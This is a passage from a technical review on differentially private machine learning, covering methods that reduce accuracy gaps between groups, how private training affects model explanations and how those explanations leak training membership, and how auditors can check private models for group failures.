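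Xu and colleagues weighted the clipped gradients so that every class counted equally, then scaled the noise to the largest weight to keep the privacy guarantee. With only 500 images of the digit 8 among 54,649 images in ten classes, the largest weight is about 11, so every update carries about 11 times as much noise. The 8s and the 2s each lost 15 points of accuracy, which for the 2s was twice the loss under plain DP-SGD. In the Dutch data with fewer women, the weighting overcorrected. Men lost 14 points, and women did 2.5 points better than without DP.

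A developer could also draw the small group's records into batches more often and calculate ε at the higher sampling rate. Members of the small group would then have the weakest privacy guarantee, a trade-off that Suriyakumar and colleagues reject for patients with unusual records.

### A separate clipping limit for each group

DPSGD-F, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, gives each group k its own clipping limit at every step:

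$$S_k=S_0\left(1+\frac{m_k/b_k}{m/b}\right)$$

Here S₀ is a base limit, b_k is the number of the group's examples in the batch, and m_k is the number of those whose gradients are longer than S₀. b and m are the same counts for the whole batch. If 10% of all gradients are longer than S₀ but 30% of the group's are, the group's limit is 4S₀.

As in DP-SGD-S, the method for evening out leakage between groups, the noise is scaled to the largest limit in use, so groups with lower limits get more protection than ε guarantees. The developer needs a group label for every training example. The counts also need noise because they come from private records, but using them adds only about as much privacy loss as cutting the gradient noise by 0.5%.

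The table shows the accuracy lost on the digits, in percentage points, compared with training without DP. The results are for 500 images of the digit 8 and ε = 6.55.

| Method | Digit 8 | Digit 2 | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, clipping limit 1 | 68.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| DP-SGD, clipping limit 5 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights for all classes | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| DPSGD-F, base limit 1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

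DPSGD-F came close to equal losses. But raising the limit for every digit from 1 to 5 removed most of the harm, needed no labels, and gave slightly better overall accuracy. The loss on the 8s was still falling at 5, the highest limit the researchers tried. On the census data, DPSGD-F kept the loss for each sex to at most 4.4 points.

The method also has trouble measuring very small groups. A batch of 256 holds two or three 8s, while the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 8, so the estimate for the 8s in any one step is mostly noise.

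DPSGD-F raises the clipping limit for groups with long gradients to make accuracy fairer, while DP-SGD-S lowers it for the groups that contribute most to make privacy fairer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) also aim for fairer accuracy in *Mitigating disparate impact on model accuracy in differentially private learning*. Their algorithm, FairDP, adjusts the influence of each class's examples during training, and they report smaller differences between classes on text and images.

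### One scaling factor for all gradients

Esipova and colleagues blame the harm mainly on the way clipping changes the direction of a step. Their method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor, which leaves the direction alone and needs no group labels:

$$\bar g_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S}{Z}\,g_i & \text{if }\lVert g_i\rVert\le Z\\[8pt]\dfrac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i & \text{if }\lVert g_i\rVert> Z\end{cases}\qquad\qquad Z\leftarrow Z\,e^{\,\tilde b-\eta_Z}$$

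Z should be larger than the norm of nearly every gradient. After each step, the algorithm makes a noisy estimate b̃ of the share of gradients whose norms exceed Z by more than a set tolerance. It raises Z if b̃ is above η_Z and lowers it otherwise.

In the earlier example, nine gradients of length 1 point east and one of length 9 points north. With S = 1 and Z = 9, each shrinks to a ninth of its length, so the sum still points north-east. Its northward component is 1, the same as under ordinary clipping, but its eastward component falls from 9 to 1. Relative to the noise, the small group's signal is therefore no stronger than under ordinary clipping, and the large group's is weaker.

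In the original experiments, with ε = 5.90 for the digits and 2.49 for the photographs, accuracy was:

| Training | Digit 2 | Digit 8 (rare) | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| DPSGD-F | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

DPSGD-Global-Adapt did best for all four groups. Its rule is mathematically the same as clipping at Z in the ordinary way and then multiplying the whole noisy step by S/Z, so it is DP-SGD with a self-adjusting clipping limit and a rescaled learning rate. The DP-SGD models in the table had a fixed limit of 1, and the results of Xu and colleagues suggest that a higher limit alone would have recovered much of the difference.

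Demelius and colleagues re-tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt on their six tasks at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings. It beat DP-SGD in most combinations on income, employment and photographs. On re-arrest it was mostly similar and sometimes less accurate, and on the digits it occasionally widened the gap. When they tuned both methods, DPSGD-Global-Adapt had a significantly smaller accuracy gap only on the photographs and the digits, where tuning DP-SGD had not helped. They consider it a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD because it seldom makes things worse, but not a dependable way to make private models fairer. They tried clipping limits only up to 1, so it remains unclear whether DP-SGD with a higher limit would do as well.

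A self-adjusting limit can also shrink too far. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* shows this on a simple task, estimating the average of numbers of which 60% are near 0 and 40% near 1. Each number's gradient is its distance from the current estimate, and the limit falls whenever fewer than half of the gradients exceed it. When the estimate is near 0, only the gradients of the 40% exceed the limit, so it keeps falling. With the limit at S, the two groups' gradients, once capped, cancel out when the estimate is two-thirds of S. As S falls towards zero, so does the estimate, although the true average is 0.4.

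The paper's remedy is a minimum value for the limit. On digits with rare 8s and on pictures of clothing, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points over a self-adjusting limit with no minimum, and by 5 points over a tuned fixed limit. The developer has one more setting to tune, although a minimum of 0.1 came close to the best result on every task. The comparison is slightly unfair to DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which tries to keep nearly all gradients below the limit, because the version without a minimum aimed for a limit that half of the gradients exceeded by a factor of 2.5.

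### Fairness constraints

Developers can also add a fairness constraint to the training objective, as Xu, Yuan and Wu (2019) did for private logistic regression. Pannekoek and Spigler (2021), in *Investigating Trade-offs in Utility, Fairness and Differential Privacy in Neural Networks*, compared those models with their own small neural networks. They left the networks' training objective unchanged and adjusted the predictions afterwards. Where a network was unsure, the adjustment gave women the favourable prediction and men the unfavourable one. The results below are for the 1994 income data, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the private models.

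| Model | Accuracy | Gap between men and women in the rate of "high income" predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.1% | 13.1 points |
| Neural network with DP | 84.0% | 13.6 points |
| Neural network with fairness step | 79.3% | 5.7 points |
| Neural network with both | 83.0% | 4.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 15.8 points |
| Logistic regression with DP | 62.6% | 8.8 points |
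| Logistic regression with fairness constraint | 77.4% | 1.0 point |
| Logistic regression with both | 74.9% | 0.3 points |

The last column measures the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, not the gap in accuracy. Because a larger share of the men had high incomes, a model that was right about everyone would have a gap of 19 points, and any model that closes the gap has to get some people wrong. The results are not enough to tell whether DP reduced accuracy more for women than for men.

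The private logistic regression with the fairness constraint has almost no gap, but it's a poor model. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right 75.4% of the time, with a gap of zero.

The neural networks did much better. Oddly, adding DP to the fair network raised its accuracy from 79.3% to 83.0%. But the fair network's accuracy varied widely without DP, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points over ten runs, compared with 0.2 with DP. Adjusting predictions after training uses no privacy budget unless the developer chooses the adjustment with private records. But whoever runs the model must know each person's sex when making a decision, and treat men and women differently because of it.

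Pannekoek and Spigler chose their privacy budgets in advance. Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023), in *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning*, instead propose an automatic search for settings where improving accuracy, privacy or fairness makes at least one of the others worse.

### Noisy votes and larger batches

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) trains models without clipping gradients. The developer splits the private records into separate parts and trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts. A final model, the student, learns only from the public examples and their noisy labels. Each record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on each example.

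*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues) compared the two methods on digits, with the 8s cut to a tenth and ε between 0.5 and 15. Over five runs, PATE was about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s. On photographs of house numbers, with the 8s cut by half, both methods got fewer than 5% of the 8s right. Random guessing would get 10%, so neither model had learned to recognise an 8, and this comparison means little.

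PATE also struggles with small groups because it divides the training data among teachers. If fifty teachers share about 585 images of the digit 8, each gets about 12. Uniyal and colleagues found that accuracy on the rare class was often higher with several teachers than with one, but that beyond ten it levelled off and then dropped significantly. Using fewer teachers would leave fewer votes to outweigh the noise added for privacy. PATE also requires suitable public data, which may be lacking for the groups that need help.

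Larger batches require no new algorithm. A batch of 2,560 holds ten times as many members of a small group as a batch of 256, and the noise stays the same. But every record takes part ten times as often, which raises ε. As a rule of thumb, ε is proportional to q√T/z, where q is the sampling rate, T the number of steps and z the noise multiplier. To keep ε fixed, the developer must use ten times the noise or a hundredth of the steps, and either change cancels the gain.

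Large batches still help in practice because the rule fails when z is below about 1, where each step causes far more privacy loss. They let a developer use more noise per step and stay out of that range, but they require computing many more gradients per step. Apart from the original digit experiment, there is little direct evidence of how they affect small groups. Demelius and colleagues included batches of 256 and 512 in their search but didn't isolate the effect of batch size.

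### When fairness methods raise leakage

Fairness methods make a model fit small groups more closely, which can reveal that members of those groups were in its training data. Esipova and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chang and Shokri, who found that fairness constraints could increase the privacy loss of certain groups. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) derive the underlying risk in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*. Under simplifying assumptions, a record's effect on the model's predictions is inversely proportional to the size of its group.

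Their July 2026 study used ten versions of tabular datasets on subjects such as credit, law school, re-arrest and medical care. They divided each into four subgroups by a protected attribute and by outcome. One subgroup in the re-arrest data, for example, might be white defendants with the favourable outcome. They trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks with five fairness methods and without any, then ran three membership inference attacks on each subgroup and averaged the results over 20 runs.

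Fairness methods did not consistently raise leakage. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which enforces fairness constraints during training, lowered it most for random forests but did poorly on the simpler models. Reweighting the training examples lowered it slightly. Leakage was highest for the smallest subgroups under every method. Overall accuracy stayed within 1 to 3 points of the original model's, but accuracy for single subgroups changed by up to 33 points.

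Adding DP brought the attacks close to guessing for most subgroups, at a very uneven cost. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced an ordinary random forest with a private one and used no fairness method:

| Dataset and attribute | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Advantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Disadvantaged group, favourable outcome | Advantaged group, favourable outcome |
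|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care, by race | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |
| Bank marketing, by age | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| Re-arrest, by race | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| Artificial data | −25.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |

In the three real datasets, the losses follow outcome rather than race or age. People with the favourable outcome lost accuracy in both groups, as they would if the private model leaned towards the unfavourable answer for everyone. The artificial data show harm to a small group more clearly. The subgroup in the first column, with only about 50 of the 2,500 records, lost 25 points. It was also the only one of the four subgroups for which the attack's accuracy stayed outside the 48% to 52% range that the researchers count as guessing.

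Combining differential privacy with a fairness method didn't reliably help. In the bank data, reweighting reduced the loss for disadvantaged people with the favourable outcome from 39.7 to 33.7 points. In the re-arrest data, that loss rose from 29.9 points to 31.4 with reweighting and to 54.4 with exponentiated gradient reduction.

Some of the methods can also weaken the privacy guarantee because they process the private records before DP training starts, for instance by generating synthetic examples from them. One person can then influence several training examples, as if their record had been copied, and the reported ε doesn't account for this.

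| Remedy | Information it needs | Evidence on the gap | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More records from the small group | Who belongs to the group, when collecting | Strong where size is the cause; little help where the larger group loses more | Cost and time of collection |
| Copying or weighting records | Group labels in training | Equal losses on digits with corrected noise, overshoot on census data | Breaks the guarantee unless the noise grows with the weight |
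| Group-specific clipping (DPSGD-F) | Group labels in training | Near-equal losses on digits and census data, against a poorly tuned baseline | Unequal effective privacy; unreliable estimates for rare groups |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | No group labels | Large gains in the first tests; after tuning, a smaller accuracy gap on two of six tasks | Weaker signal relative to noise |
| Minimum clipping limit | No group labels | Worst class 5 to 10 points better on images | One more setting to tune |
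| Fairness constraints or adjusted predictions | Group labels in training or at each decision | Closer rates of positive predictions, which is not equal accuracy | Lower accuracy; possibly more leakage |
| PATE | Public data like the private data | Better on rare digits, uninformative on house numbers | Many models to train; too many teachers hurt small groups |
| Larger batches | No group labels | Smaller gap on digits, but with higher ε | More computation per step |

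## Does private training make a model harder to explain, and do explanations leak data?

When a model misses more disease in one group of patients than in another, its developers need to find out why before they can choose a remedy. They often use post-hoc explanations, which account for a trained model's predictions, for example by scoring how much each input feature counted. DP could make these explanations less useful if its noise makes the model use input features more erratically. Explanations can also weaken privacy, because they give an attacker more information than the predictions alone.

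### Kinds of explanation, and how to test them

A feature score measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. For images, a saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients averages this sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to mark the regions that influenced the prediction. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the others. LIME fits a simple linear model to the real model's behaviour around one input.

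Other explanations consist of examples. A counterfactual is a similar record that would get a different answer, such as the same loan applicant with a slightly higher income. A tool may also show the training cases most like the one being explained, or trace a prediction to the training records that influenced it most, as Suriyakumar and colleagues did with influence functions.

A faithful explanation reflects what the model did. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) used two common tests of faithfulness on text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a review is positive. If the probability is 30% without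 the top three words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 85% with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05.

These tests are not conclusive. A review with missing words, or an X-ray with blank patches, looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the damage itself. Manna and Sett (2024) add in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* that nobody knows the true reasons for a network's output, so explanations can't be checked against them.

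Faithfulness can also differ between groups of people. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites work by Dai and colleagues, who found this quite common for neural networks. A model could then be equally accurate for two groups while its explanations misled doctors more often about one of them. The experiments on DP below compare datasets, models and diseases, not patient groups, so they don't show whether private training widens such gaps.

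### Does private training change the explanations?

Manna and Sett trained three image networks on chest X-rays, using 2,000 images showing pneumonia, 2,000 showing tuberculosis and 2,000 showing neither. They trained each network without DP and with DP-SGD at six values of ε from 0.4 to 10. Then they ran five explanation methods on the test images for which the private and ordinary networks gave the same answer.

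With Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, more than 45% of the pixels had opposite signs in the two networks, counting for the diagnosis in one and against it in the other. Two unrelated maps, each half positive, would disagree on 50%. Grad-CAM disagreed on more than 15% of the pixels, the limit the researchers had set, in 30% to 40% of images. Saliency maps passed, but they contain only positive numbers and could not fail. For the methods that passed, the researchers compared how the two networks ranked the pixels:

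$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of pixels in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average τ never exceeded 0.32, which means that about two-thirds of the pairs kept their order, when chance alone would give half.

Manna and Sett conclude that standard explanation methods are incompatible with DP models, but their result doesn't establish this. Their test assumes that two networks with the same design that give the same answer reach it in similar ways. If private training changed how the network reached its diagnosis, a faithful explanation should change too, and would fail the test.

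The experiment also doesn't compare two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points, whose maps might differ almost as much. All the tuberculosis images came from a collection that supplied no healthy ones, so a network could have recognised the disease partly by how that collection's images look. The accuracy and agreement results are also hard to reconcile. Nearly all the private networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, at roughly 95%, so a private and an ordinary network must agree on at least about 90% of images. Yet in about 30% of the comparisons they agreed on half or fewer.

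Manna and Sett cite Saifullah and colleagues (2024) as reporting that both DP and federated learning may make feature scores noisy. This is the most direct evidence here about federated learning without DP.

Dhaini and colleagues tested each explanation against the model it came from, but they applied DP to the text rather than the training. Three programs rewrote each text with random changes, working word by word, by paraphrase or on the whole document. The researchers then fine-tuned five language models on the rewritten texts and explained their predictions with four methods. The table's scores run from 0 to 1, with faithfulness weighted three-quarters and classification performance one-quarter. Each cell gives the score at the strictest privacy setting, then at the loosest.

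| Texts | No DP | Word by word (ε = 1 to 3 per word) | Paraphrase (ε = 118 to 165 per token) | Whole document (ε = 500 to 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.71 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
| Film reviews | 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.44 |
| Customer reviews | 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.54 |

Heavy rewriting lowered the scores, while some looser privacy settings matched or beat the models without DP. The gains are probably not meaningful. On the news articles, the score without DP had a standard deviation of 0.20 across models, more than twice the largest gain. An ε above 100 also guarantees practically no privacy.

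A low comprehensiveness score may reflect a faithful explanation of a worse model. A model that is 95% sure of one of two answers can lose 45 points of confidence before it is undecided, but a model that is 60% sure can lose only 10. A poorly trained model will therefore tend to score low even if the explanation picks exactly the right words. On sufficiency, an unsure model tends to look better than it should, because it has little confidence to lose.

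### Private decision trees

A decision tree's prediction can be followed through its yes-or-no splits. A random forest is harder to follow because it takes a vote of many trees. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) therefore explains a forest's prediction with a short list of conditions from well-performing trees that voted with the majority. In the paper's example, the forest predicts that a credit applicant will not default because she is female, has paid her last three bills on time and had a bill below $434.50 two months ago. Such a list at least shows a developer that the model uses the applicant's sex.

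They trained forests on four tabular datasets with ε between 0.001 and 1 and measured the features shared by the private and ordinary explanations as a fraction of all the features in either. The overlap was between 0.39 and 0.87 with 10 trees and between 0.88 and 1 with 1,000 trees. The overlap hardly depended on ε.

That stability is weak evidence that explanations survive private training. With 1,000 trees, the lists include most features, so they have to overlap. With or without DP, the algorithm picks its splits at random and uses the private records only to choose the label at the end of each branch. On the income data, the ordinary forests were 75% to 76% accurate, about what a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone. Explanations can stay the same because the model has learned little in either case.

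In the federated trees of Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, DP does affect the splits. Each tree picks a split at random, with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\times\text{gain}}{2\Delta}\right)$$

where the gain is the improvement from the split and Δ is the most that one record can change it. Suppose Δ is 1 and two splits have gains of 0.5 and 0.1. At ε = 10 the better split is 7.4 times as likely as the other, but at ε = 0.01 they are almost equally likely. Strict privacy therefore spreads the tree's decisions over many features.

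Oliveira and colleagues predicted household energy use with 20 simulated clients. Humidity in one room was the most important feature at every setting except ε = 0.01, where importance was spread more evenly and the model's error was 1.18% higher than without differential privacy. They call the effect on explanations significant in one place and minor in another. Some of their importance scores were read directly from the trees, so the order changed because the model itself used different features.

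A clean test would score each explanation against the model it explains and compare private models with several ordinary ones trained from different random starts. None of these four experiments did both for a network trained with DP-SGD.

### Inside a privately trained network

There is little evidence about the internal features of privately trained models. Manna and Sett measured how similar the activity in each layer was between the private and ordinary versions of their networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. In EfficientNet, similarity fell from about 0.9 in the first layers to between 0.39 and 0.47 in the last. The private and ordinary versions of the other two networks stayed more alike.

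The amount of noise seems to matter little here. In EfficientNet's last layers, similarity was 0.44 at both ε = 10 and ε = 0.4. Clipping, or training the network a second time, may account for more of the difference. The researchers also tested whether the two networks' outputs were sensitive to the same layer activity, and found a statistical link in at most 7% of layers. They interpret this as independence, but failing to detect a link doesn't prove there is none. Cresswell reports that DP-SGD tends to produce less smooth decision boundaries, which could make gradient-based scores erratic.

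Manna and Sett also cite Lucieri and colleagues (2023), who looked for directions in a network's activity that match human concepts in biomedical images. After DP training, these directions were less accurate on average and more variable. None of this work shows which features a private network fails to learn, or whether small groups depend on them more. The federated experiment with circuits examined failed classes, but without DP.

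### Why a feature score can reveal membership

The lower loss on training examples that membership inference exploits usually comes with higher confidence, and a confident model reacts less to small changes in its input. In a simple two-class linear classifier, the saliency score of feature j is the size of

$$p\,(1-p)\,w_j$$

where p is the predicted probability and w_j is the feature's weight. If the model is 99% sure about a patient it was trained on and 80% sure about a similar new patient, the new patient's scores are 16 times as large. An attacker who sees only the scores can guess that patients with small ones were in the training data.

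Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) based an attack on this, which is described in *SoK: Taming the Triangle*, a survey by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023). Methods such as LIME, which change the input and watch the output, resisted the attack better. The altered inputs often don't resemble real data, which may also make these explanations worse.

Counterfactuals leak for a related reason, because training examples tend to lie further from the decision boundary than unseen ones. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 attack studies and found very uneven results. In one set-up with credit data, an attacker using counterfactual distances identified 5.1% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. On income and diabetes data, several versions of the same attack performed close to random guessing.

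### Leakage at default settings

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, built an attack that uses only the explanation. They tested 15 explanation methods on classifiers of small photographs and traffic signs, and report that default settings leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had found. The increase varies widely. Each cell below gives the share of training images identified by the strongest earlier attack, then by the new one, when the attack wrongly flags one in 1,000 other images as training images. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image.

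| Explanation method | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.8% / 4.9% | 16.0% / 16.4% | 1.7% / 43.5% |
| SHAP | 3.9% / 5.0% | 15.7% / 11.8% | 1.3% / 28.8% |
| LIME | 4.0% / 10.3% | 16.3% / 10.5% | 1.3% / 21.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 4.1% / 10.4% | 16.3% / 6.8% | 2.1% / 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 3.9% / 1.0% | 15.8% / 6.8% | 1.9% / 0.7% |

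The set-up favoured the attacker, because Ben Hmida and colleagues kept the best of 20 runs and let the attacker practise on a model trained with some of the target's training images. When they removed that overlap, the result on the ten-class photographs fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME, but barely changed for most other methods.

A bigger problem is that the strong results appeared only when the researchers drew the attacker's practice non-members from a different kind of data than the members. When both were of the same kind, the attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% of the training images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The attack may partly detect unfamiliar images rather than membership. The results for Anchors, a method that explains predictions with if-then rules, fit this suspicion. The attack found 43% of the training images of an ordinary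 model and 62% for a model trained with DP, which should have reduced leakage.

### What the defences cost

Developers can reduce leakage from some explanation methods by tuning their settings, such as the size of the image patches that the method hides. For methods without such settings, Ben Hmida and colleagues capped extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise. Across all methods, they report that leakage fell by between 46.5% and 95%, while explanation quality fell by an average of 3.3%.

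The 3.3% covers only the cases where quality fell, and the worst single loss was 8.4%. "Quality" here means stability, or how little the explanation changes after a small change to the input, so even a blank map would score perfectly. For saliency maps on the 100-class photographs, stability improved by 98.7% after the defence, which the researchers attribute to the added noise. They had considered a measure closer to faithfulness but dropped it because its values varied too much between methods. How much the defence would harm a doctor who relies on the map is unknown.

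These defences come with no formal guarantee either. When the researchers trained the same models with DP-SGD at ε between 8 and 10, leakage also fell below 1% for most methods, but the models' performance dropped by 2.5% to 10%.

### Which explanations the guarantee covers

The post-processing rule resolves much of the conflict between privacy and explanation. The model's privacy guarantee covers any feature score computed only from the private model and the input being explained, but it doesn't cover explanations that use the private records again.

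| Explanation | What the method consults | Does the model's guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, Grad-CAM | Model and input | Yes |
| SHAP | Model, input and reference values for absent features | Only if the reference values are public or private in their own right |
| Counterfactual | Model and input, and in some methods training records | Only if the method uses no training records |
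| Similar training cases | Training records | No |
| Tracing to influential records | Training records | No |

A developer can easily cross this line by releasing counterfactuals. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, trained networks on brain-wave recordings to tell whether a person's eyes were open. Without DP, the accuracy of a membership inference attack rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker could also see counterfactuals. At ε = 3, it rose from 27% to 79%. The quality of the counterfactuals hardly changed under DP.

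Ezzeddine and colleagues built their counterfactual generator from the training data, so the network's privacy guarantee did not cover the generator's output. This may explain why DP helped so little once they released the counterfactuals, though they do not make this point. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an accuracy of 27% is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the measure.

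DP training also does not stop an explanation from revealing the data of the patient whose prediction it explains. In a linear model, the SHAP score of feature j is w_j times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If the average blood glucose is 100, the weight is 0.02 and the score is 1.6, the patient's glucose is 180. Anyone who knows the model and the feature averages can calculate this value from a leaked report. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday describe similar reconstructions from SHAP reports on commercial AI services.

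Manna and Sett propose leaving the model non-private and showing doctors only the predicted label and a heatmap with added noise. The physicians they consulted found these heatmaps useful at ε = 4 and above. But the noise is scaled to hide differences of up to 16 pixels in a heatmap, and a training record could change every pixel slightly, so the noise does not give the people in the training data a DP guarantee. Manna and Sett accept that releasing labels from a non-private model is a compromise.

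### Similar cases and tracing a failure to its source

A doctor may trust a prediction more after seeing three past patients with similar scans. Those scans are training records, and no amount of noise in the model protects them. An attacker can check whether a known patient's record was used in training by submitting it and seeing whether the tool returns it, since a training record is often its own best explanation. Ferry and colleagues describe how Shokri, Strobel and Zick used a tool that returned influential records to recover most of a training set when each record had many features. Shokri's team also explored datasets by using each revealed record to find the next.

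Ferry and colleagues report that outliers and hard-to-classify records from minority groups are more exposed than majority records, partly because they are more likely to appear in explanations. Suppose 5 of 10,000 training patients have a rare disease, 5,000 have a common one, and the tool answers each query by showing three patients with the same disease. One query about the rare disease reveals 60% of its patients, while one about the common disease reveals 0.06%. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday also found that outliers and difficult records repeatedly leaked more, and they recommend that researchers stop reporting only an average for everyone.

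A hospital could take similar cases from a public collection or from patients who have consented, but these sources may also have few records from small groups.

Tracing a failure to the training examples that caused it conflicts with privacy most directly, because it requires finding records with a large effect on the model, and DP limits the effect of every record. Suppose a model trained without a certain scan would have a 5% chance of misdiagnosing a patient. At ε = 1, with a negligible δ, adding that scan can raise the chance to at most 13.6%. Developers can therefore attribute few of a strictly private model's failures to a single record. A particular error may instead come from the noise added during training, in which case retraining with fresh noise could remove it.

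The limit on influence is looser for a group of records than for a single record, as group privacy implies. Twenty mislabelled scans from one clinic can have a large combined effect even at ε = 1, and a developer with access to the records may be able to find them. Sharing a list of these scans outside the hospital would reveal who was in the training data. The developer could instead use part of the privacy budget for the explanation, as Patel and colleagues (2022) did for feature scores. But with only twenty patients, noise that hides any one of them can also hide the labelling error they share.

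## Can an auditor still check a privately trained model for group failures?

An auditor can test a model trained with DP as they would any other model, by running it on patients whose diagnoses and groups are known and comparing error rates between groups. Because post-processing doesn't weaken DP's guarantee, the auditor can repeat the test any number of times without using any of the training patients' privacy budget. Auditing becomes harder when private training comes with restrictions on what the auditor may see.

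| The auditor cannot see | Checks that still work | Checks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Error rates by group on separate test patients | Counting the group's training examples, finding the records behind a failure |
| Single clients' updates | Testing the shared model at each hospital | Finding the client whose update harmed a group |
| Group labels | Overall error rates | Any comparison between groups |

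Leakage audits also need the training records. Suleymanov and colleagues could measure membership inference for each subgroup only because they knew who was in the training set.

An auditor also needs to check the privacy claim. Recomputing ε requires the noise multiplier, the sampling rate, the number of steps and the unit of privacy, and published work often omits some of these. Mohammadi and colleagues list the accounting method for 29 medical studies that used DP-SGD, but found no information on it for eight. Even a correct ε is not evidence that the model is equally accurate across groups.

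### A private audit in numbers

Reporting a model's exact accuracy on a small group can reveal information about the patients in the test set. Suppose a hospital reports that its model was right for 45 of 50 patients from the group, and a week later for 45 of 51. Anyone who knows who joined the test set in between can tell that the model got that person wrong. Staff who are already allowed to see the records can work with exact figures. The risk arises when results leave the hospital, and adding DP noise to them can limit it.

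The usual tool for releasing a single number is the Laplace mechanism, which Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, define in two steps. The auditor works out the sensitivity Δ, the most that changing one record can change the result. The mechanism then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, whose standard deviation is √2 times the scale. In a group of n patients, one patient can change the accuracy by at most 1/n. If the true accuracy is p, the two sources of error are

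$$\text{DP noise}=\frac{\sqrt2}{n\,\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad\text{sampling error}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Sampling error comes from the chance choice of test patients, and it also affects audits without DP. The relevant n is the size of the group, not the whole dataset, as Watson notes. The table assumes that the model is right 90% of the time and detects 90% of true cases, and that 10% of patients are sick. Errors are in percentage points.

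| Measure and group | DP noise at ε = 1 | Sampling error | Noise is the larger error when ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 50 patients | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, 5,000 patients | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Share of cases detected, 50 patients (5 sick) | 28 | 13 | 2.1 |
| Share of cases detected, 5,000 patients (500 sick) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.21 |

Differential privacy adds only modestly to the error in measuring a group's accuracy. An audit of 50 patients is already weak without the added noise, because sampling alone gives a standard error of 4.2 points and a margin of error of about 8. The noise raises these to 5.1 and about 10.

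Missed diagnoses are harder to audit. Only five of the 50 patients are sick, so one patient can change the detection rate by 20 points, and at ε = 1 the noise makes the result useless. A larger ε helps little, because sampling error alone is 13 points. The X-ray studies with three or four sick patients in an age group also had large sampling error, even without DP in the audit. With 100 sick patients from the group, noise at ε = 1 would fall to 1.4 points and sampling error to 3.

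These figures apply when the size of the group and the number of sick patients are public. If either is secret, the hospital also has to release a noisy count, which uses more of the privacy budget.

### Overlapping groups and repeated audits

Suppose a hospital reports accuracy by sex, five age bands and four racial groups. No patient is in two age bands, so reporting all five uses no more of the privacy budget than reporting one. But every patient appears in all three breakdowns, so using ε = 1 for each breakdown gives a total of 3. If the hospital instead divides a total of 1 equally among them, the noise in the reported accuracy for a group of 50 rises from 2.8 points to 8.5.

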